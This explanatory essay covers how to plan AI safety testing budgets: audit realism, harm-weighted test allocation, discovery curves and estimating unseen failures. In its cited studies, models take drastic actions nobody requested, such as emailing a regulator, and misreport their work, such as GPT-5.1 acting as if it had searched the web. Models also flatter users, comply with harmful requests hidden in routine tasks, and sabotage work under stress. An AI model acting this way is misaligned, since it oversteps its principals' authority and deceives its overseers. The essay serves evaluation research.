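Ahlqvist and colleagues asked a copy of the target model to criticise each of the auditor's planned actions and choose the most realistic version. To measure success, they showed the model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The share of comparisons in which the model chose the audit rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Running coding audits inside the software that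 real coding agents use also raised Sonnet's share in those audits from 9% to 21%. The models could still usually recognise the improved audits when they saw them beside a real conversation.

The extra realism used computing that could have been used for more searching. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead gave the auditor 235 turns and let it go back and try different routes, it found more worrying behaviour than the realistic audits did. But the routes with the most worrying behaviour were far less realistic. Even the most realistic route for Sonnet 4.6 won only 18% of its comparisons with real conversations, against 28% for the realistic audits.

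Realism also changed which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, even though it had refused the same requests when they were put more bluntly. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell. Many of its failures in the ordinary audits were drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found clear wrongdoing and had no one to consult. The realistic audits rarely created such situations. A cheaper, less realistic search can therefore miss some failures and exaggerate others.

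An evaluator can instead begin with a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes public records of ordinary coding sessions and has the auditor continue from there, so the target receives a real history. This works best for situations that have already been recorded. If a situation has never occurred, the evaluator still has to invent the setting, and could use a cheap, broad search to find possible failures before spending more to recreate the most serious ones realistically.

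## One budget divided by each rule

The example in this section is invented. An evaluator has 300 tests for an office assistant that can misbehave in four ways.

| Behaviour | Failure probability | Harm of one failure | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident advice | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Privacy leak | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| File deletion | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Sabotage | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 |

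The evaluator knows all these figures, which no real evaluator would. Every test costs the same, is independent of the others and can reveal only the behaviour it targets. The judge makes no mistakes, and every use creates the conditions for all four failures.

The chance of seeing a behaviour with failure probability *p* at least once in *n* tests is one minus the chance of a clean run:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

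With 75 tests, the evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing a privacy leak (1 − 0.98⁷⁵) but only a 0.7% chance of seeing sabotage.

Adding up the four chances gives the average number of behaviours found. Multiplying each chance by the harm of one failure and then adding the results gives a second score, the harm found.

| Plan | Advice tests | Leak tests | Deletion tests | Sabotage tests | Behaviours found | Harm found |
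|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 2.10 | 115 |
| Most behaviours | 36 | 108 | 156 | 0 | 2.41 | 64 |
| Most behaviours, with feedback (averages) | 10 | 44 | 108 | 137 | 2.42 | 200 |
| Most harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.03 | 296 |

### How each plan arises

The second plan uses greedy selection to find as many behaviours as possible. After *n* tests of a behaviour, another test adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected number of behaviours found. The first test for overconfident advice adds 0.1, so the evaluator starts there. After 16 of these tests, the next would add 0.0185, less than the 0.02 from a first test for privacy leaks, so the evaluator begins testing for leaks as well. By the end of the budget, another test of any of the three most common behaviours would add about 0.0023. A first test for sabotage would add 0.0001, so the evaluator would not run one until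 test 1,111.

The plan leaves out sabotage because its goal counts sabotage and overconfident advice as one behaviour each, not because the tests were chosen greedily. Greedy selection can fall short of the best plan when tests overlap, but these tests don't, and no other fixed division of 300 tests finds more behaviours on average. Dividing the tests equally among the behaviours finds slightly fewer behaviours but nearly twice as much harm, and the 0.7% chance of catching sabotage accounts for almost two-thirds of that harm.

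Under the last plan, the evaluator multiplies each gain by the harm of a failure. The first test for sabotage then adds 1, compared with 0.5 for the first test for file deletion, and the 300th test for sabotage still adds 0.97. With a larger budget, the evaluator would run more than 6,900 tests for sabotage before testing anything else. The average score is 296, but the evaluator finds sabotage and scores 10,000 about 3% of the time, and finds nothing the other 97%. If all 300 tests are clean, they show only that the failure probability is probably below 1%, which is 100 times the true figure.

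Evaluators can improve the plan for finding the most behaviours, within the same budget, if they stop testing each behaviour at its first failure. With a limit of *N* tests, the average number used is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)/*p*, which is about 10 of the 36 tests for advice, 44 of the 108 for leaks and 108 of the 156 for deletion. This frees about 137 tests on average without changing the chances of finding those three behaviours. Using the freed tests on sabotage raises the harm found from 64 to about 200.

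An evaluator who trusts the probabilities can make more use of feedback by testing for one behaviour until it appears and then moving to the next, in the order advice, leaks, deletion and sabotage. This finds 2.7 behaviours on average, more than any plan in the table, and about 180 units of harm.

In the airline study by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed in any recorded trial. With a budget of 50 trials, uniform testing used 34% of them on those scenarios, while Thompson sampling with scenario features used 2.8%. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count this as waste avoided, but they caution that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and has not been shown to be safe. Each scenario had only 6 to 17 recorded trials, so one that failed once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly have been among the 24.

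### If developers repair what the tests find

The ranking changes if the aim is to reduce the harm that remains after repairs. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares ways of testing software by how often the program would still fail after programmers fixed every fault the tests revealed. It describes a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that hardly ever affect users, so the program becomes scarcely more reliable.

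Their model treats all failures as equally serious, but it can easily be extended to account for harm. The assistant causes 1.8 units of expected harm per use, the sum of the last column in the first table. If the developer completely fixes every behaviour found, equal shares remove 0.42 units on average, and the plan for finding the most behaviours removes 0.55. Putting every test on sabotage removes only 0.03 units on average, because the evaluator has a 3% chance of finding it and fixing it removes 1 unit.

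The right score depends on what happens after release. With a million uses, all four behaviours would almost certainly occur. If each does its harm once, after which everyone notices and the developer fixes it, the evaluator should use the harm-found score, which counts the full 10,000 units for finding sabotage beforehand. If failures recur unnoticed, the harm removed per use is the better measure. That measure probably suits overconfident advice, and the harm-found score suits an irreversible catastrophe.

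### Making sabotage easier to trigger

The rarity of sabotage limits both scores for the plan that tests only for it. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing sabotage in ordinary conditions. If stress conditions, such as an impossible deadline and a chance to disable monitoring, raised the probability of sabotage to 0.01 per test, the plan's 300 tests would have a 95% chance of finding it. The average harm found would rise from 296 to about 9,500. The harm removed per use would rise from 0.03 to 0.95 if the repair also works in ordinary use.

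Stress conditions also change the plan for finding the most behaviours. They make sabotage twice as likely to appear in a test as file deletion, so greedy selection would give sabotage 106 of the 300 tests and a 66% chance of discovery. Frankl and colleagues show that, in a program with one fault, deliberately searching for the fault beats imitating ordinary use for the same number of tests if a search test is more likely than an ordinary one to trigger it.

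Like any search steered towards failure, stress testing doesn't show how often sabotage would happen in normal use. Three failures in 300 stress tests suggest a probability of about 1% under stress. If such conditions make up 1% of ordinary use, and sabotage never happens otherwise, it would happen about once in 10,000 uses. If they make up one use in 100,000, the same test results would imply a rate of about once in 10 million. Importance sampling, which reweights the test results, can sometimes correct for the difference between stress tests and ordinary use.

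Difficult tests can reveal little about how often a model misbehaves. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. They used the results to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the predictions were right 92% of the time. Predictions from difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

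Replaying ordinary conversations has the opposite weakness. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula gives a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once.

### When the figures are wrong

The next table keeps the ordinary failure probabilities and changes one assumption at a time. In the second column of results, the evaluator rates the harm of sabotage at 1,000 when it is really 10,000. In the third, the evaluator rates it at 10,000 when it is really 100. The last column gives the chance of finding, by accident, a fifth behaviour that is missing from the list.

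| Plan | Harm found, original figures | Sabotage rated too low | Sabotage rated too high | Chance of finding a missing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 115 | 115 | 41 | 53% |
| Most behaviours | 64 | 64 | 64 | 44% |
| Most behaviours, with feedback | 200 | 200 | 65 | 43% |
| Most harm | 296 | 79 | 3 | 24% |

Wrong harm scores do the most damage to the plan that relies on them. When the evaluator rates sabotage ten times too low, the plan for finding the most harm gives 276 tests to file deletion, 24 to privacy leaks and none to sabotage. Smaller mistakes would matter less, because the plan would still put every test on sabotage at any rating above about 5,200 and would drop it entirely only below about 1,250. The feedback plan is unaffected because sabotage remains the most harmful behaviour on the list and so still receives the freed tests. Overrating sabotage is worse,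 because all 300 tests still go to it but find only 3 units of harm on average, far fewer than any other plan finds.

Errors this large are plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks might be. On the survey's scale, "substantial" financial harm meant $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" meant more than $100 billion. The experts put considerable probability on both the middle and the top of the scale, so their uncertainty about a single risk could span a factor of 1,000 or more.

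Experts can also disagree about the cases that matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes.

Wrong probabilities can do just as much damage to the plan for finding the most harm, because it depends on harm multiplied by probability. If sabotage occurs once in a million uses instead of once in 10,000, the harm found again falls to about 3. The evaluator is unlikely to notice the mistake, because the 300 tests would find no sabotage 97% of the time if the rate were one in 10,000 and 99.97% of the time if it were one in a million.

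The forecasts by Williams and colleagues suggest how large such errors can be. Most were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, and errors of that size would leave at least some of the tests on sabotage in the plan. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2, and an error that large would remove all of them.

A plan for finding the most behaviours can tolerate some errors in the estimated probabilities. If the evaluator mixes up the probabilities of privacy leaks and file deletion, the average number of behaviours found drops only from 2.41 to 2.35. Testing one behaviour until it fails is riskier. If the evaluator does this with overconfident advice and the developer has already fixed it, all 300 tests will go to that behaviour and find nothing. With a limit of 36 tests on that behaviour, the evaluator would still find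 about 173 units of harm.

When probabilities are uncertain, a planner can assume the least favourable values in a plausible range. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Robust Budget Allocation via Continuous Submodular Functions*, did this for advertising budgets, where the chance of persuading a customer follows the same formula as the chance of finding a failure. In simulations, plans that treated the estimates as exact did worse than the cautious plan when the probabilities turned out unfavourable, and sometimes persuaded nobody. The cautious plan's advantage was largest when the budget was small.

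This kind of caution can backfire in safety testing. Suppose the evaluator knows only that sabotage has a failure probability between one in a million and one in 10,000. Sabotage is hardest to find at one in a million. Planning for that value guarantees finding 79 units of harm on average, but gives sabotage no tests. This avoids wasting tests but leaves users no better protected against sabotage. An evaluator worried about severe harm would do better to reserve tests for sabotage or look for conditions that make it more likely.

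No plan tests directly for a missing behaviour, so the evaluator can find it only by accident. The last column of the table shows the chance of finding the missing fifth behaviour if it appears in 1% of the tests for one of the other four and the evaluator has no idea which. With equal shares, each of the four gets 75 tests, so the chance is 53% wherever the fifth appears. Putting all 300 tests on sabotage gives a 95% chance if the behaviour appears there and none if it appears elsewhere, or 24% on average.

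Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, give a general version of this result for software. If a tester divides the possible inputs into separate groups and tests each in proportion to its size, the chance of seeing at least one failure is never lower than with the same number of purely random tests. This is because the chance of a clean result is a product of the groups' pass rates, and a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean. Under the conditions they study, no other way of dividing the tests guarantees this wherever the failures lie. The guarantee applies to equal shares if the four groups of scenarios are the same size. It doesn't account for how much harm the failures do.

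Behaviours missing from the test list are a practical problem. In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it had released a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to flatter and agree with users. Its evaluations before release generally looked good, but none specifically tracked this behaviour. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off.

Later that year, GPT-5.1 began using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before release, even though nobody had listed it as a behaviour to test for. The behaviour was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the same audit would catch a rare one.

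## Whether further testing brings diminishing returns

When new failures become rare, an evaluator may decide that more testing isn't worth the money. That decision assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a test never adds more than it would have added earlier. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection depends on the same assumption. The assumption provably holds for one simple kind of testing, but real evaluations often don't meet the proof's conditions.

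### Testing from a fixed source

Suppose every test comes independently from the same source, such as a random sample of user requests, and the model doesn't change. Each test has a probability *pᵢ* of revealing failure kind *i*. The next test reveals kind *i* for the first time only if all *n* earlier tests missed it and this one doesn't. Adding up these chances for every kind gives the expected number of new kinds from the next test:

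gain = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

Each further test multiplies every term in the expected gain by 1 − *pᵢ*, which is less than 1 for any failure that can occur, so the expected gain always falls. Evaluators don't know the probabilities, but they can approximate the gain from their test results using Good–Turing estimation, which the next section covers.

Many kinds of failure can remain undiscovered even when further tests find new ones less and less often. Suppose a model has ten common kinds of failure, each appearing in 2% of tests, and 100 rare kinds, each appearing in one test in 10,000. At first, an evaluator finds a new kind about once in five tests. After 500 tests, they have almost certainly seen all ten common kinds, and a new kind turns up only about once in 105 tests. About 95 of the 100 rare kinds are still undiscovered.

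The expected gain from another test also falls if the evaluator weights each kind of failure by its harm, but it can fall very slowly. Suppose one kind of failure has a 10% chance of appearing in each test and a harm of 1, and another has a one in 100,000 chance and a harm of a million. The expected harm found by the first test is 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 units. After 1,000 tests, the expected number of new kinds of failure found per test has fallen by a factor of about 10,000, but the expected harm found per test has fallen only to 9.9.

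A run of tests without severe failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist. If the evaluator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the severe failure existed, 1,000 tests without it should lower that probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### What each new find costs

Software testers have measured how quickly discovery slows down. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. (Böhme also worked on the comparison of random and systematic testing described earlier.)

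They found that finding more vulnerabilities in a fixed time required exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines finds one more vulnerability, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many machines. Finding known vulnerabilities faster takes far fewer extra machines, because doubling the machines halves the time. They calculated that 512 machines could reproduce in under a minute the crashes that one machine had taken almost six hours to cause.

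Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by dividing the times recorded in their tests by the number of machines, rather than by running that many. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and with no overhead. Real machines would do worse, so new finds would require even more computing than the estimate implies.

This happens because the failure probabilities vary widely. A failure with probability *p* is likely to appear once the number of tests is well above 1/*p*, and unlikely to appear while the number is well below that. Suppose the kinds of failure have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A thousand tests would find about ten kinds, 2,000 about 11, and a million about 20, so each doubling adds about one kind. Böhme and Falk's simulations with similarly spread probabilities showed the same pattern. They note that the law does not hold if all the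 failures are equally likely or only one is left.

Some programs also departed from this pattern. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than the equivalent of eight. On libxml2, which reads XML files, growth in coverage unexpectedly sped up. The researchers continued that test for three months and found two separate phases of steady growth. An evaluator who had extrapolated from the first phase would not have predicted the second.

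### Discovery curves for AI

If AI failures followed the same law, evaluators could cheaply recheck known failures but would pay more and more for new ones. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a law of this kind for language models used for one fixed purpose, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction. They assume that the number of distinct kinds of failure grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, *T*:

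kinds found ≤ *A* + σ ln *T*

Here *A* and σ are constants that depend on the use. With the planning value of 1.85 for σ, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more would take about 220 times as many.

The paper presents the logarithmic law as a postulate and acknowledges that evidence is missing. Its estimate of σ comes from the final totals of published catalogues, such as 17 kinds of error among at least 10,000 failures. Nobody had published a curve showing how many kinds appear as the number of failures grows. A single total isn't enough to tell a logarithm from a power law, which the paper also considers. Reaching 22 kinds would take about 17,000 failures in total if the number of kinds grew with the square root of the number of failures, and about 149,000 under the logarithmic law.

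The number of kinds of failure also depends on how finely researchers divide them. The catalogues behind the estimate cover mathematics, coding and general questions, but agents that use tools over long tasks may produce new kinds faster. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that new kinds can keep appearing without limit when use is unrestricted.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, studied how the results of testing AI agents change with the number of tests. Their tool, SafeAudit, uses an AI model to list sequences of actions an agent could take with its tools, then turns them into realistic scenarios. To find out what an existing benchmark misses, they condense the benchmark into a short set of safety rules and add these to the agent's instructions. If the agent still acts unsafely in a new scenario, they count that scenario as not covered by the benchmark.

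Researchers increased the number of scenarios from 10 to 100 in two environments. The uncovered rate, which is the share of scenarios that exposed an unsafe action the rules didn't prevent, rose and then plateaued at a different level in each environment. The researchers interpret this as a diminishing marginal gain. But a plateau at 50% would mean that about half of the new scenarios still exposed such an action. To learn whether new kinds of failure were running out, they would have to count distinct kinds as the tests accumulated.

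Chen and colleagues sorted the uncovered cases into patterns in a separate analysis. In most environments, more than half of the cases showed patterns missing from the original benchmark. This is evidence of gaps in the benchmarks, but it doesn't indicate how many patterns remain.

### When the test generator is exhausted

Even a curve that counts distinct kinds of failure can flatten while many kinds remain undiscovered. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, but a test generator produces only tests about office email, which can trigger just 40 of them. The discovery curve will flatten at 40. The formula for the expected gain still holds, but the other 60 kinds have zero probability under this generator and add nothing to the sum.

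The uncovered rate in the SafeAudit study depended heavily on the choice of generator. In one health environment, with the older GPT-4o-mini as the agent, each of three generators produced 500 scenarios. The uncovered rate was 20% when an AI model wrote unsafe scenarios directly, 22% when it started from categories of risk, and 70% with SafeAudit. But in one social media environment, SafeAudit's rate was 18%, lower than the 21% from starting with risk categories. An evaluator who used only one generator could not have noticed these differences.

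An adaptive generator can also narrow its search. In three runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacks on each behaviour were 37–39% less varied in meaning by the 12th round, although they succeeded more often than at the start. The generator had shifted towards hypothetical questions. The loss of variety was smaller among attacks of similar length. The experiment also stopped when the loss reached a set level, so the figures don't measure how much variety a typical search loses.

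### Failures that need several conditions

So far, each failure has had its own fixed chance of appearing in a test, but some problems show up only when the evaluator combines two results. One test might show that an agent copies passwords into its notes, and another that strangers can read those notes. If neither fact matters alone, each test is worth 0 by itself, but the two together are worth 1 because they reveal a leak.

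Suppose several other tests each reveal a minor fault worth 0.1, and the evaluator can run only two tests. Greedy selection chooses a minor-fault test in both rounds, because either half of the leak adds nothing on its own. It ends with 0.2, while choosing both halves of the leak would yield 1. If the minor faults were worth 0.001 each, it would end with 0.002, so greedy selection does not guarantee any fixed percentage of the best result.

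The value isn't submodular, because the second half of the leak adds 0 to an empty set but 1 to a set that contains the first half. A function is supermodular if the gain from adding an item never shrinks as the set grows.

Software failures that need several conditions are common, but the number of conditions is usually small. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. But in planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing pairs revealed only about half of the engine and interface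 bugs.

Testing every pair of options takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. A system with 20 settings and ten options for each has 10²⁰ combinations but only 19,000 pairs of options. Each test covers 190 pairs because it sets all 20 settings at once, so covering every pair takes at least 100 tests. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that does it in 180. Covering every combination of four options would take about 20,000 tests.

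Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions when strong assurance matters. *TestifAI* (2026) describes how researchers have used the method to test deep-learning systems.

This table shows a covering array for three conditions that might affect an AI agent. Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no".

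| Run | Ambiguous instructions | Pressure to succeed | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The four runs would miss a failure that needs all three conditions, which may be a realistic risk. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found no violations when models acted as plain chatbots, but found them in stress tests designed to combine ambiguity, pressure and authority to act. Adding a fifth run with all three conditions would test for such a failure.

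In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models the same tasks in a clean environment, with each of four hazards alone, and with all the applicable hazards at once. The hazards included a message from someone with no right to change the task and a tool that failed without indicating whether its action had gone through.

With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The unauthorised message was the most damaging single hazard on average, causing agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks they had passed in the clean environment. Lia and Dipta attribute a failure to an interaction between hazards if it appears in the combined run but in none of the single-hazard runs. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an agent can behave differently on another attempt, but an evaluator who tested hazards only one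 at a time could miss the rest.

Kuhn and colleagues caution that covering arrays may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. AI agents take many steps in sequence, so the order in which the conditions arise may matter. The agents' failures are also partly random. If a pair of conditions causes a failure 5% of the time, the evaluator needs about 60 runs with that pair to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

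### Set-up costs

Some testing produces nothing until the evaluator has made a large investment. Suppose an evaluator can find one new failure for every $1,000 spent on simple chat tests. Building a realistic simulated company would cost $6,000, after which each new failure would cost $200 to find. With $7,000, the evaluator would find seven failures using chat tests or five using the simulated company. With $10,000, the evaluator would find 10 using chat tests or 20 using the simulated company.

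An evaluator who judges each dollar by its immediate gain would never start building, because the first $6,000 of spending yields no findings. The solution is to compare whole packages, counting the set-up cost together with the tests that follow.

Individual tests can also need a minimum amount of time or computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how models' scores rose with more computing per task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens (fragments of text). On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones, which generally kept improving with larger budgets. These are tests of capability, but a safety evaluator who gives every agent a short run could likewise conclude that no failures remain to be found when the agents simply needed longer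 runs to show them.

### When one find makes others more likely

The failure probabilities don't change in the proof for a fixed source, but the evaluator's estimates of them do, and one discovery can suddenly make further tests more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent tends to invent results when a tool fails. If it has this tendency, it will fail half of the tests that involve a broken tool, and otherwise it will pass them all. The evaluator counts a failure in each new kind of task as a separate find. The first test with a broken tool has an expected gain of 0.05 finds. The expected gain from the next test rises to 0.5 if the agent fails the first, and falls to about 0.026 if it passes.

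Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give the condition that rules out such increases. Write Δ(*t* | *r*) for the expected gain of test *t* given the results *r* so far. The value is adaptive submodular if further results never raise the expected gain of any remaining test:

Δ(*t* | *r*) ≥ Δ(*t* | *r*′) whenever *r*′ includes all the results in *r*

Golovin and Krause (2011) prove a guarantee for tests with diminishing returns, meaning that a test's expected gain never rises as results from other tests come in. If no test has a negative expected gain, always running the test with the largest expected gain next achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of tests. The guarantee weakens gradually if the evaluator can't identify the best test exactly. For example, always choosing a test with at least half the largest available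 expected gain still guarantees 39%.

The condition holds if the evaluator counts only the first failure in each scenario and results from one scenario provide no information about the others. A passed test lowers the scenario's estimated failure probability, and once a scenario has produced a failure, testing it again adds nothing to the count. The broken-tool example violates the condition because all the tests depend on the same hidden tendency.

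Greedy selection can be almost useless when testing does not bring diminishing returns. Suppose a serious failure occurs in exactly one of 100 workflows, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. One log records the failure's row and another records its column, and reading a log uses as much of the budget as testing a workflow. With a budget of three, the best plan is to read both logs and then test the workflow they identify, which always finds the failure. Greedy selection skips the logs because reading either one first brings no immediate gain, so it tests three workflows and finds the failure 3% of the time.

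Golovin and Krause call problems like this "treasure hunting". They prove that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast method can in general guarantee any fixed share of the best plan's value. The evaluator can sometimes avoid this difficulty by measuring gain differently, such as by the number of workflows ruled out in the grid example. The first log rules out 90 workflows, while testing a workflow rules out about two on average. Greedy selection would then read both logs first and find the failure every time. Golovin and Krause show that ruling out possibilities in this way is adaptive submodular when the results contain no errors.

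### New methods and repaired models

A new test method changes the chance of seeing each failure, so the gain from further testing can jump after a long decline. In the earlier sabotage example, stress conditions raised the chance of seeing sabotage from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which makes the first stress test about 100 times as valuable as another ordinary test. Practitioners responding to Böhme and Falk's findings made a similar point about fuzzing. One said that a fuzzer given the structure of valid inputs covers more code with a fraction of the computing. A declining yield is therefore sometimes a reason to spend the next part of the budget on a better method.

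Repairs also change the model, which Golovin and Krause's theory doesn't directly address. If a developer retrains a model to fix failures found in 10,000 tests, those tests provide only indirect evidence about the new version, which may have failures that the old one lacked. A repair can also expose an existing failure. For example, an agent that used to give up at the third step of a task may now reach the tenth and have its first opportunity to delete files.

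### What guarantee survives

When returns don't diminish, greedy selection can still have a guarantee if the gain from combining tests isn't too much larger than the sum of their separate gains. The submodularity ratio, γ, which Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced in 2011, measures how close a problem is to being submodular. The evaluator takes a set of tests already chosen and a group of further tests, then divides the sum of the gains from adding each further test separately by the gain from adding them all together. γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all possible sets and groups, up to a maximum of 1.

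If γ is 1, the value is submodular. If two tests are worth 0.2 each on their own and 1 together, their separate values add up to 0.4, so the fraction is 0.4 / 1 and γ can't be above 0.4. In the password example the fraction is 0 / 1, so γ is 0.

For a value that never falls when the evaluator adds a test, greedy selection achieves at least this share of the best possible value:

1 − *e*^(−γ)

The share is 63% when γ is 1, 39% when it is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.1 and zero when it is 0. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, improve the guarantee by also considering curvature, α, which measures how much a test's gain can shrink as the evaluator adds others. Their guarantee is

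(1 − *e*^(−αγ)) / α

An α of 1 gives the percentages above. If gains never shrink, α approaches 0 and the guarantee rises to γ, so a γ of 0.5 guarantees 50% instead of 39%. When γ is 0, the guarantee is zero for every value of the curvature α.

These results are hard to apply to a real evaluation. *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017) explains that nobody can feasibly calculate γ or α exactly for a general problem, because the number of conditions to check grows exponentially. With only 20 tests, there would be on the order of a trillion. Engineers can sometimes derive a lower limit for γ from the structure of a problem, but an evaluator who doesn't know how a model's failures interact can't do this. Checking a few pairs can prove that γ is low but not that it is high.

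### Checks before stopping

Evaluators can plot their own discovery curves from results they already have. They group the failures into distinct kinds, draw random subsets of different sizes from the tests, and count the kinds in each subset. Averaging over many subsets of each size removes the effect of the order in which the tests were run. Suppose 1,000 tests find 20 kinds of failure on average, 2,000 find 24 and 4,000 find 28. If the pattern continues, finding the next four kinds will take another 4,000 tests, and the four after that another 8,000. At $2 a test, the first four would cost $8,000 and the second four $16,000.

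Severe failures need a separate calculation. In the earlier example, the expected harm from sabotage could still be as high as 100 units per use after 300 tests without a failure. The evaluator can compare this figure with the harm from the failures that testing is still adding to the main curve.

An evaluator can check whether a plateau comes from the generator by spending part of the remaining budget on a different one, or by asking another team to write scenarios without seeing the first set. If the old generator found nothing new in its last 200 tests and a new one finds five new kinds of failure in its first 200, the plateau came from the old generator. The evaluator can also plant known failures in a copy of the model, as in the AuditBench study. A generator that misses many of the planted failures has probably missed real ones too.

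Checking for interactions between conditions can take relatively few runs. Eight conditions that are each either present or absent, such as a deadline or a broken tool, give 256 combinations, but six well-chosen scenarios cover every combination of any two conditions. Running each scenario 60 times takes 360 runs, compared with 15,360 for all 256 combinations. If a scenario reveals a failure, the evaluator can remove one condition at a time to find out which ones the failure depends on.

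An evaluator choosing scenarios to cover a list of behaviours can calculate a bound on how much a better selection could add. Because coverage is submodular, the best *k* scenarios can cover at most what the current selection covers plus the *k* largest gains available from adding a single scenario. Suppose 20 scenarios cover 150 behaviours and no other scenario would add more than one. The best 20 then cover at most 170, so the current selection achieves at least 88% of the best possible coverage, compared with the general guarantee of 63%. The bound applies only to scenarios that have already been written.

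After any repair, the evaluator should rerun the tests that revealed the original failures. If the repair had no effect on a failure that appeared in 1% of runs, about 300 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it again. The evaluator also needs new tests from the original source, because the list of original failures won't include any that the repair introduced.

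## Estimating what testing has not yet found

A slowdown in discoveries shows that new kinds of failure are getting rarer, but not how many remain or how often users will encounter them. The best evidence about both comes from the kinds that have appeared only once or twice. If nearly every kind found so far has appeared many times, the next failure will probably be a repeat. But if many have appeared only once, the evaluator could easily have missed any of them, and has probably missed others that are just as rare.

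Biologists worked on this problem long before software testers did. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes Corbet's question from the questions of how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species and how many species exist in total. The chance for the next butterfly is usually the easiest of the three to estimate, and the total is the hardest.

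### The chance that the next test finds something new

The standard estimate of the discovery probability comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose an evaluator has run *n* tests, each of which reveals at most one failure. Take one test out and pretend that it is still to come. It would reveal something new only if no other test had shown the same kind of failure. If *f*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, that is true of *f*₁ of the *n* tests, so

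discovery probability ≈ *f*₁/*n*

The formula for the expected gain from another test, Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, leads to the same result:

1. Kind *i* appears exactly once in *n* + 1 tests if one test shows it and the other *n* don't. Any of the *n* + 1 tests could be the one, so the chance is (*n* + 1)*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.
2. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number that appear exactly once in *n* + 1 tests.
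3. Dividing by *n* + 1 leaves Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, which is exactly the expected gain after *n* tests.
4. The evaluator has run only *n* tests, so they use the count from those and divide by *n*. As *Forking* (2026) points out, this really estimates the discovery probability one test earlier, which hardly matters when *n* is large.

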